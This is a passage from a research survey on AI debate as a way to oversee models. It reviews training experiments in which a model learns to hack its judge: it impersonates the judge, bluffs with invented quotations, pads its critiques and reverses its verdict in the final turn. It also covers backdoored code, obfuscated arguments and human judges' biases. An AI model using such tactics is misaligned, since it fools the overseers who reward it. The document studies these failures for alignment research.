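An older result also counts against the structural explanation, at least for debate in general. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, successfully trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate QuALITY questions. In their simpler game, each debater defended an assigned answer in two speeches, and the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, could read only the parts of the text that the debaters quoted. Unlike Guan and Hou's models, the Llama model was also trained on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4 before any self-play.

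Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent showed no such trend. These figures don't measure a ceiling on debate's performance. Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers, so one debater always had to defend a wrong one. The experiment therefore could not show whether debate training makes a model more likely to choose the right answer.

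### Debate training in mathematics

The best evidence on that question comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model supplies the reward.

Alice and Bob were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different instructions. Alice solved a competition mathematics problem, Bob criticized her solution, and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. It gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favored Alice, for example, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The debate ended after one critique and did not branch into a tree of subclaims.

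Kenton and colleagues compared this with two other ways of rewarding the same model. In one, the judge saw Alice's solution without a critique. In the other, a program checked her answer against the known one. They measured accuracy on problems that the model had not trained on:

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critique | 72.6% |
| Judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
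| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The judge solved only 66.7% of these problems on its own, so in both cases a weaker model successfully supervised a stronger one. Bob's critiques closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap, or about 45%. Debate training still ended slightly below training on known answers, by 2.6 points.

Going by the margins of error that Kenton and colleagues report, the 45% figure could be anywhere from about 20% to about 70%. They did only one training run with known answers, compared with three with the judge alone and four with debate. They also note that their statistics treat several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

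Comparing peak accuracies also understates the difference Bob made. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while her reward kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy rose more slowly and then held steady. A developer who lacks the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training. Without Bob, they would reach 72.6% only by luck, but with Bob they would get roughly 74.7% by letting training run.

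Debate required more computation. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the size of each training update to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems.

### What Alice learned without an opponent

Judge hacking means raising the judge's reward without raising correctness. When Alice faced the judge alone, she learned to insert comments in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. She also claimed authority, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

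In debate, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but the impersonation did not develop. Kenton and colleagues measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. It fell steadily without Bob but held up much longer with him.

A judge can be misled even when it is no weaker than the model it judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied training in which a model's reward comes from its own judgements of answers, without a correct answer for comparison. That model also became more persuasive but no more accurate.

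Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems, and the results suggest why models learn to hack the judge so easily. Skill at satisfying the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. The researchers argue that the same weakness in a judge can be exploited on every question, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. A few exploitable problems in a large set could therefore seriously harm training.

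Two other remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, Alice learned to hack the judge faster than before. Asking her to write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and her accuracy later fell quickly. The second result is a little discouraging for methods that depend on small checkable steps, although numbering the steps of a finished solution is much cruder than building an argument tree.

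### When the critic hacks the judge

Bob could hack the judge as well. In early runs without a length limit, his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because their length swayed the judge. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting his visible critique to between 50 and 150 words, with no limit on his private thinking. They regard hacking as the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrain the players.

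Even with the limit, Bob differed from the critic that the theory assumes. Some of his critiques pointed to steps that Alice had skipped. Others quibbled over wording, such as whether "number" meant a real or a complex one. Under one version of his instructions, he was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But his only reward was what Alice lost, so he never gained by admitting that she was right, and by the end of training he rarely did so.

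In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that this matters less than it seems to. Only Alice's opening answer matters after training, so they consider it acceptable for Bob to lie as long as his attacks teach her to answer correctly. They compare him to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

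The argument works only if the judge rejects wrong solutions more often than right ones, but the judge can make many mistakes. Suppose Bob is so persuasive that the judge accepts only one correct solution in ten and one wrong solution in a hundred. Alice's reward is still ten times higher on average for a correct solution, so training favors it.

An experiment that another team published in July 2026 seems to show this happening. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on easier mathematics problems. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, Alice's accuracy rose while Bob exploited the judge with spurious critiques. In a longer version of the game, Bob learned to call a solution correct at first and then denounce it in the last turn, when Alice could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. With a weak judge, Alice's performance still ended up between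 that of a model trained only on the judge's verdict and that of one trained on known answers, although this was a single run. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of these problems, and they think this led the team to limit the model's reasoning artificially.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the word limit may leave Bob unable to explain a subtle flaw. Debate would then reward a wrong answer in a new way, because Bob would know where the mistake is but not have room to show it. The narrow rounds of recursive debate could help, as could checking the critiques themselves. Li and colleagues mention that developers have already used a debate-like method in large-scale training for mathematics, in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism.

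Kenton and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which Alice could reply to Bob. With the normal judge, the reply didn't help. They then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob now bluffed constantly, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and writing his claims in capitals. Alice's replies were no more restrained, but her accuracy was higher with the reply than without it, and nearly as high as under the normal judge with a single critique.

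In a further test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training gradually overrode this instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They call the test mild because an instruction is easier to override than a habit learned in training.

### Why debate stopped short of known answers

Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy under debate levelled off before it reached 77.3%. One possible reason is that Alice and Bob stopped learning, which the researchers checked by pairing earlier and later versions of the two players. Bob improved for roughly the first 25% of training and Alice for the first 40%, after which neither made consistent progress. The players did not cycle through strategies, as opponents in self-play sometimes do. Play had settled, but not necessarily into the outcome the theorems promise, in which honesty is the best strategy.

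Another possible reason is the judge. A toy experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* (2026), isolates the judge's effect by not training the debaters. The judge, a small neural network, classifies an image after seeing four of its 36 squares. Alice names a class, then she and Bob take turns revealing squares, hers to support the class and his to undermine it. A computer calculates the best possible play for both, so training can't fail and neither debater can hide anything from the other.

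The next table shows how often Alice named the right class against a judge trained only on random squares. In the "one player" column, she chose all four squares herself.

| Images | Judge sees everything | Debate | One player | Average over random squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 95.3% | 90.4% | 93.5% |
| Items of clothing | 90.5% | 79.6% | 72.6% | 79.4% |
| Photographs | 70.9% | 47.8% | 40.9% | 49.1% |

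Debate beat the single player every time, but on photographs it scored 23 points below the first column. Four squares could have given the judge enough information, because the judge came within a point of that column in all three rows when a helper chose the squares to guide it to the right class. But Alice names the class she can best defend to this judge, which is often wrong.

So debaters can perform well below what they know even when they play perfectly and nothing is hidden. The 2.6-point shortfall in the mathematics experiment is therefore not evidence of obfuscated arguments, because a judge with exploitable habits would be enough to explain it.

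The last column of the table also weakens the case for debate. If nobody chooses the squares and Alice simply names the class that the judge favors on average over all possible selections, she does about as well as debate does. Bob seems to help mainly by keeping Alice away from the rare squares that fool the judge. When the researchers trained the judge on the games, it became harder to fool, and debate lost its advantage. On handwritten digits, the single player then scored 94.4% and the best debate 94.1%, in the version where the judge could see Alice's answer.

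Part of the benefit Kenton and colleagues measured may likewise come from compensating for a judge that never learns. Images are a poor test of argument, though, because the players could only point at squares.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

Researchers can also optimize debaters' answers without training, by having a model write many answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest. This costs less than a training run and is easier to analyze. Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, did this for both sides of the debate. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, more than 50,000 texts in all, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, scored every exchange. The team could then calculate the result if Alice picked the best of ten solutions and Bob picked the best of ten critiques,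 or for any other combination.

The main experiment used 28 questions: programming problems, ARC-AGI puzzles about patterns in colored grids, and mathematical proofs in Lean. The team chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time.

When the judge alone chose among the solutions, accuracy rose by about 20 points on the grid puzzles but fell on the programming problems as the number of solutions increased. This drop is judge hacking without any training. Adding a critique stopped the drop, and adding a reply raised accuracy further on both the programming problems and the puzzles. On the Lean proofs, a critique raised accuracy but adding a reply lowered it.

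Longer debates contain more text, so the team also gave Alice extra room to think, equal to the length of the debate. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs.

Optimizing Bob made no clear difference, and an ordinary critique was about as useful as the best of ten. In a follow-up, one of the researchers found that extra critiques helped considerably when the judge's scores were averaged over all of them, but usually didn't help when Bob used them to find his strongest attack. This would be a problem for debate as a training game, since its theory depends on an opponent who looks for the weakest point.

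Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. With a critic that did not learn, debate did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes worse, so they consider it essential to train Bob together with Alice. The two findings may be compatible, because picking the best of ten or twenty solutions puts only mild pressure on a fixed critic, which the critic may withstand, while a long training run gives Alice time to learn what the critic misses. Arcadia Alignment's team suggests much the same, and adds that its samples were too small to detect a modest benefit from a better Bob.

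The team did not compare these results with selecting solutions by known answers, so they don't show where the upper limit on performance lies. That comparison would have been demanding, because if each solution independently has a 30% chance of being right, a perfect checker choosing among ten will find a correct one 97% of the time.

### Looking for obfuscation in the transcripts

Judge hacking and obfuscation both let a false answer win, but improving the judge helps only against hacking. A hacked judge makes a mistake that a better judge would avoid. Against an obfuscated argument, even a perfect judge would not help, because Bob cannot point to a false step. Nearly all the failures above are judge hacking, since capital letters, impersonation and invented quotations would not fool a careful reader.

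One of Arcadia Alignment's programming problems, on which choosing stronger critiques lowered accuracy, comes closest to obfuscation. The program must find the cheapest mix of two kinds of machine for a given workload. Its search method works only if the cost falls to a single lowest point and then rises, but because machines come in whole numbers, the cost goes up and down in steps. Bob identifies this flaw in his strongest critique, but the program correctly handles the "concrete failing case" he offers, as he admits in the same critique.

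The program fails on a small example. Suppose one machine handles ten units and costs 11, and another handles one unit and costs 1. Fifteen of the small machines can handle 15 units at a total cost of 15, but the program discards that option at its first step and returns 16. Bob had found the faulty step but could not demonstrate the fault, whereas an obfuscated argument would have kept him from finding the step at all. He also had to write without private reasoning, which makes it much harder to search for a failing case. If he could have run code, he would probably have found one in seconds.

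A second transcript, which the team presents as a success, shows how little the judge could check. Alice had guessed a formula for the average length of a random walk that must visit every point of a branching network. One critique gave the average for a network with a center and two tips as 6 steps, which matched the formula. The judge then put the chance that Alice was right at 59%. When a stronger critique gave 4 steps for the same network, the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

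The correct value is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first tip and four more on average to reach the other. The judge was right to reject Alice's formula, but it did so by accepting a sum that was also wrong. A mistake stated just as confidently might have led it to reject a correct solution.

None of these experiments was likely to produce an obfuscated argument. The mathematics debates had one or two replies and no tree of subclaims, and most solutions were short enough for Bob to read every line. Guan and Hou used a tree, but it was shallow and the players could hardly follow it.

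Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob separately, with the correct answers available, on solutions from a fixed Alice. He learned to say whether her answer was right reasonably well when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. He could apparently recognize more wrong answers than he could get the judge to reject. Obfuscation would produce this pattern, but so would a judge whose verdicts were noisy or hard to change. Kenton and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, though they did not study these transcripts in detail.

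To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask Bob to mark the first false line in each solution he believes is wrong, and have an expert check his choice. If he usually marks the right line, the judge is at fault. If he is right that the answer is wrong but cannot find the false line, the solution is an obfuscated argument, like the physics arguments in 2020.

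## Judging stronger models through debate: how much of their knowledge gets through

Experiments with untrained debaters need less compute than training runs and measure more directly how much of a model's knowledge reaches the judge. Researchers stage debates between copies of a strong model, on questions with known answers, in front of a weaker judge. They can compare the judge's accuracy with and without the debate to the strong model's accuracy on its own. If the judge is still less accurate than the strong model after the debate, some of that model's knowledge has not reached the judge.

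### A second opinion on code and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles. Alice, the stronger model, wrote a solution. Bob, a copy of the same model, decided whether it was correct, and the two exchanged arguments. The weaker model, which could see the whole problem and the whole solution, then judged the solution.

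Bob's opinion is the fairest measure of what the stronger model knew, because he answered the same yes-or-no question as the judge. The error rates that Elasky and colleagues report give these accuracies:

| Debaters / judge | Task | Judge alone | Judge after debate | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 76% | 92% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 63% | 81% | 78% |
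| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 83% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | 75% | 78% | 76% |

In the top three rows, the judge's accuracy after the debate was about the same as Bob's, so nearly all of Bob's knowledge about the solutions reached the judge. In the other two rows, Bob was barely more accurate than the judge, or slightly less accurate, and had little to contribute.

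However, overall accuracy obscures a serious weakness in catching wrong solutions. Opus 4.6 got 47 of its 119 usable puzzles wrong, and the judge accepted 22 of those solutions after the debate, compared with 19 when judging alone. Bob had accepted 24. Debate also cut the number of correct solutions the judge rejected from 25 to one. For this pair, then, debate greatly improved completeness but did not improve soundness. The larger Qwen pair showed the opposite pattern. The judge accepted a wrong solution on 17.0% of problems alone and 8.7% after debate, while its rejections of correct solutions barely changed.

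These debates were also less adversarial than the ones theorists study. Bob was free to agree with Alice, and he gained nothing by winning. The judge could therefore match Bob's accuracy just by adopting his opinion. In a zero-sum debate, Bob has to attack correct solutions too, so the judge learns nothing from the mere fact that he objects.

### What a judge needs before debate helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when Bob is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks his objections instead of just summarizing them. How many problems the judge can solve seems to matter less. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself but gained a lot from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing.

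One programming problem shows a judge using an objection well. The task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. Alice's program rejected a total only if it was smaller than the number of nodes. Without a debate, the judge reran the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. In the debate, Bob pointed out that the smallest possible total for *n* nodes is 2*n* − 1, so a tree with three nodes cannot have a total of 3 or 4. The judge derived this minimum itself, tried a new case and rejected the program.

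The gpt-oss judge wrongly rejected a simpler objection. Bob pointed out that Alice's program prints 4 when the input is zero, though the right answer is 1. The judge drew up a table in which the program treated zero as a special case. The three-line program had no such rule, but the judge declared it correct with 99% confidence.

When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without Bob and 16–31% with him. These figures are rough, because Claude Opus classified the transcripts and nobody checked its labels against a human's. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

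Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped a weaker judge more than a stronger one. They scored judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to performance on correct and on incorrect solutions. The smaller Qwen judge scored 0.66 alone and 0.83 after the large Qwen model debated. A judge as large as the debaters scored 0.80 alone and 0.84 after debate. With debate, the smaller judge therefore did slightly better than the larger one did alone.

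Part of that gain, however, came from the judge's instructions to distrust Alice's defense and look for a failing case, which led the smaller judge to reject correct programs. With simpler instructions, it scored 0.75 alone and 0.85 after debate, so the gain fell from 0.17 to 0.10.

The results in mathematics are weaker. The team later tried about 740 problems with known final answers:

| Debaters / judge | Judge alone | After Alice's unopposed defense | After debate |
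|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Debate did better than an unopposed defense in all three rows, but better than the judge alone only in the first. In the other two, Bob only undid some or all of the damage from Alice's one-sided defense. Whether debate appears to work therefore depends on which baseline it is compared with.

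### People, facts and prior beliefs

Earlier studies found the clearest gains from debate when the judge lacked information. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the relevant lines, so part of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, removed the debaters' information advantage. Debate then did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly, according to Shah and colleagues.

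Debate experiments with human judges had mixed results after 2020. Debates of one or two turns did not help judges answer difficult reading questions. Shah and colleagues describe later work in which debate was effective when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

More recent debaters have done better with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One copy defended a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The researchers balanced the human judges so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Someone who believes that will probably also be wrong about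 how the United States regulated them.

This table compares people with AI judges that the researchers had not primed with any belief:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

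Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People gained 16 points, but they started below chance and ended only about eight points above it. Part of the gain could have come from people abandoning a false belief and then guessing, which would make them right half the time.

People who judged the debates also remained far less accurate than the debaters probably were. Most of the AI judges answered at least 85% of the questions correctly before any debate, and Opus 4.5, the debating model, outperforms them on standard benchmarks. If it knew at least as much as they did, people's accuracy after debate was about 30 percentage points below its own. The gap narrowed when small groups voted after the debate, with more weight given to confident members. Their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Further discussion within the groups did not help.

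Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing facts, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. The AI judges already knew most of the facts. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it answered 13% of questions correctly before the debate and 8% after it. With the same instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 4% to 20%. The models may have kept the belief partly because they were instructed to argue from it.

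A simpler kind of help, letting people question the model, brought them closer to its level. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They chose the questions so that an older OpenAI model would get exactly 75% right. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after questioning the model. Those who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers reached 73%, and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

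By this measure, four fifths of the model's advantage got through. But people would have scored 75% by simply copying the model's answers, so using their own judgment made them slightly less accurate. Overall accuracy is a poor measure, because a developer mainly needs judges for the questions the model gets wrong. On those questions, people who had read both arguments did better than people who had not. Recchia and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated, but it is a better argument for showing a judge both sides than the overall accuracy is.

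### When the debaters are much stronger

None of these comparisons shows how debate would fare as the gap in ability widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* using Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven. They measured each model's general ability with ratings based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, then calculated separate ratings for how well it judged debates and how well it misled judges.

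The study uses these ratings to estimate how often debate would succeed if the model under oversight were 400 points ahead of the first judge. Even with intermediate steps, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, debate would succeed only 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who tosses a coin. The other three oversight games in the study have much lower success rates, between 9% and 14%, but a random player almost never wins those games.

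The estimated success rates for all four games fall further as the overseen model gets stronger, although the rate for debate cannot fall much below that of a coin toss. These figures are extrapolated from fitted lines, and no judge in the study faced the whole chain of debates. The direct measurements are more encouraging. On the main question set, accuracy rose with the strength of the judge and did not fall as debaters got stronger. The second result makes sense if stronger debaters argue better for both the true and the false answer. On questions about a source text, the judge may have been weak partly because it could not read the text.

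### Weak judges or hidden flaws

Judges can go wrong even when an argument is short and they can see all the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, each in three short speeches. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or an early piece of information meant to influence how judges interpreted everything after it.

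The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14 points. This may overstate the usual effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. Speaking order had a larger effect than any trick. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Developers can stop speaking order from favoring either side by balancing it across many debates, but this does not make individual verdicts more accurate.

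People who explained their verdicts by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave reasons. This doesn't prove that pointing people towards such evidence would help, since careful readers may notice it more often.

A better judge could have avoided all these errors, and someone could supply missing facts, but neither remedy works against an obfuscated argument.

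The errors in the programming and puzzle debates look like ordinary mistakes rather than obfuscation. In 7% to 20% of cases, Bob approved a wrong solution because he thought it was right. Elasky and colleagues say that the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their experiment because that concern assumes a single argument and a single rebuttal. This reason is unsound, since flaws are hardest to find in arguments that branch over many levels. Their conclusion is still reasonable, because their debates had no such arguments. In the three pairs that benefited, the whole gain came from Bob's opening statement, and further exchanges left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged.

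A correct verdict also doesn't show that anyone found the flaw or even checked the argument. In one early mathematics debate, Alice reached the right number by assuming that a certain sequence was the best possible. The whole solution depended on this assumption, and Bob accepted it before doing any arithmetic. A test based only on the final answer would count this debate as a success.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts have either confirmed each solution or marked its errors, so researchers can check whether a critic objects to the real mistake or has merely persuaded the judge with a bad argument. If debate gets worse on harder questions, the marks would also help show whether judges are struggling to follow or debaters are relying more on false claims.

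But expert annotations are least likely to include the flaws that matter most here, because a capable Bob may well find any error that an expert could find and mark. Planted errors avoid this problem, because the experimenter knows where they are even if nobody else can find them.

In another of their games, Engels and colleagues had one model hide a backdoor in a program, so that the program passed the ordinary tests but failed on a chosen input. A second model inspected the code. Even the strongest attackers succeeded only about half the time against the weakest inspectors. More capable attackers produced more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to spot. However, the attacker knew exactly where the flaw was, unlike a debater with an obfuscated argument, and the programs were short competition entries.

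None of these studies isolates obfuscated arguments. An experimenter could do so by planting a single false step that makes the conclusion false in arguments of increasing length. The experimenter would tell Bob and a copy of Alice that the conclusion is wrong and ask each to find the step. If both find it in short arguments but do no better than chance in long ones, the long arguments are obfuscated. The judge could then rule on the same arguments with the false step pointed out, which would show how many of the remaining errors are the judge's own.

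## Ways past the argument tree: learned background knowledge and machine-checked proof

After the 2020 debates, Barnes and Christiano saw two ways to supervise a model whose decisions rest on large, fragile arguments. One was to look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws. Formal proof is the clearest case, although there a computer program finds the flaws. The other was to find a way to trust what a model has learned from its training data, without making the model defend that knowledge in every debate. Imitative generalization is an attempt at this. Some theorists have also studied judges whose answers follow a regular pattern. Li and colleagues' lower bound holds only if human judgement is a black box, so such patterns might offer a way past it.

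### Going through the data once

Some knowledge, such as a physicist's sense that energy arguments work better than force arguments, rests on more past examples than debaters can review each time it matters.

Imitative generalization, which researchers also call learning the prior, goes through the data once, in advance. Paul Christiano proposed the method, and Barnes (2021) explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. The aim is to produce a text that tells people what they would have learned if they had studied all the data themselves. (A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the data.) It works like this:

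1. Propose a text, *z*, of background assumptions.
2. Ask people how plausible *z* seems before they look at the data.
3. Have people use *z* to predict the answers in the training data, which the developers already know.
4. Revise *z* and repeat, keeping the text with the highest score.
5. Give the winning text to people and have them use it to answer new questions.
6. Train a model to imitate those answers.

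The score of a text is

ln *P*(*z*) + Σ ln *P*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *z*),

where *P*(*z*) is the plausibility people give the text, and *P*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *z*) is the probability they give the right answer *y*<sub>*i*</sub> to example *x*<sub>*i*</sub> when they rely on the text. If people judged both perfectly, this would be the ordinary Bayesian way to compare hypotheses.

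People can't rate every text against every example, so models learn to imitate their ratings. Because the plausibility of a long text is hard to put a number on, people compare two texts at a time, and a model works out scores from the comparisons. Whenever the search reaches new kinds of text, developers have to collect more human judgements and retrain these models.

The main difference from ordinary training is that people, rather than the network, apply old lessons to new kinds of cases. When the network does this, nobody knows in advance which lesson it will apply. Here the models only imitate people on the kinds of cases the models were trained on, and developers can check the imitation at any time by asking a person the same question.

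The method could help with translation from a language that a model has learned only by reading. The winning text might be a grammar and a dictionary. If a debater then invented a meaning for a word, the opponent could point to the dictionary entry, and changing that entry would make the text worse at predicting other sentences. Barnes imagines debates that end in either a step of reasoning or an appeal to the text.

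### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the method with photos of dogs. In the labeled photos every husky stands on snow, but in the new ones some stand on grass. The people labeling them know about dogs in general but not about breeds. Suppose there are 200 labeled photos and two candidate guides, one describing a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf and the other describing it as any dog on snow.

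If people using either guide give the right label a 95% probability on every photo, the data don't favor one guide over the other. But people might find the first guide 1,000 times as plausible, because breeds differ in how the dogs look and not in where they stand. The first guide is then chosen, and people using it will recognize a husky on grass. A network trained directly on the photos could easily learn the rule about snow instead.

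This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because a guide's score includes its plausibility only once but is multiplied by its accuracy on every photo. Snow is easier to recognize than a resemblance to a wolf, so people using the snow guide might assign the correct label a probability of 99% instead of 95%. Over 200 photos, that difference multiplies to a factor of about 3,800, which outweighs the initial 1,000-to-1 odds in favor of the sensible guide. One labeled photo of a husky on grass would reverse the result, but the method is meant for cases where the data contain no such photo.

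In an extreme version of the problem that Barnes described to Filan, a text could tell people to copy the output of a large neural network. It would fit the data very well, but people would again be trusting a network they don't understand. To beat it, a readable text has to predict nearly as well as the network, since with enough data even a small difference in accuracy overwhelms any reasonable prior. If no such text exists, developers have to forbid the instruction to copy the network and accept worse performance than the unconstrained system's.

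### What a text can hold

The main open question about the method is whether readable texts can match neural networks. Barnes expects that writing down everything a vision model knows about images would take an extremely long text. Barnes told Filan that doing the same for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, would be "horribly inefficient" and that the people using the text would have no idea what was going on. Such texts are also hard to find, because gradient descent doesn't work directly on words. Barnes suggests having people demonstrate how to improve a text and training a model to imitate their edits.

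In another version, *z* is a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. Barnes compares this to helping a blind person label the photos. Given only text, the person would have to go through each photo pixel by pixel and calculate where the edges are. A network with parts labeled, for example, "floppy ears" and "tail" could do those calculations, and the person could reason from its results.

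However, the notes may be wrong. If a note calls the snow detector a husky detector, people will label the training photos just as accurately. They can catch the mistake only by looking at the network's structure and noticing that ears, tail and coat contribute nothing to the classification. The method therefore depends on progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

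A text that nobody can read in full may also have harmful content hidden in it. If the system searching for the text has goals of its own, it could include assumptions that look reasonable and fit all the known data but push people towards particular answers in new cases. Barnes hopes that people could use debate or amplification to question a text too long to read. But its passages may interact in ways too complicated for people to judge them one at a time, and a single misleading passage might be enough to do harm. Showing that a text contains no such passage therefore requires a long, fragile argument of the kind that debate handles badly.

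In 2021 Barnes told Filan that the researchers had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, although Christiano was vaguely optimistic. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later overview, also treats the idea as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan for alignment.

### Seventeen million lines

Mathematical proofs are the standard example of fragile arguments, and a program can check them in place of the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an "optimistic hope" that every relevant problem either depends precisely on every step, as proofs do, or rests on plenty of noisy evidence, as scientific findings do. If so, a protocol could require debaters to prove every mathematical subclaim in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

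Lean rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow, so obfuscation doesn't work in arguments that can be written in Lean. In the ten-level logic tree, for instance, Alice can't complete the proof because she can't prove the one false leaf, even though neither she nor Bob knows which leaf it is.

Machine checking was recently applied to a proof 17 million lines long, written in Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, on November 20. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that they had certified it as correct the next day, after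 several independent checks.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported computer checks that confirmed the result, including a check of a 76,000-line version of the proof that appeared on November 25. The longer version has about 17 million lines. At ten seconds a line, a person would need more than five years without sleep to read the longer version and about nine days to read the shorter one. Debate would not have helped much with the longer version, since if it had a single false line, a judge who checked one line at random would have a 1 in 17 million chance of finding it.

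Lean could also make partly mathematical arguments much easier to debate. Suppose a claim rests on 99 subclaims that must all be true, and 97 of them are mathematical. If Alice proves those 97 in Lean, only two subclaims can still be wrong, and the argument's sensitivity falls from 99 to 2. Over three such levels, the number that determines how much work Li and colleagues' protocol takes falls from 99³ = 970,299 to 2³ = 8.

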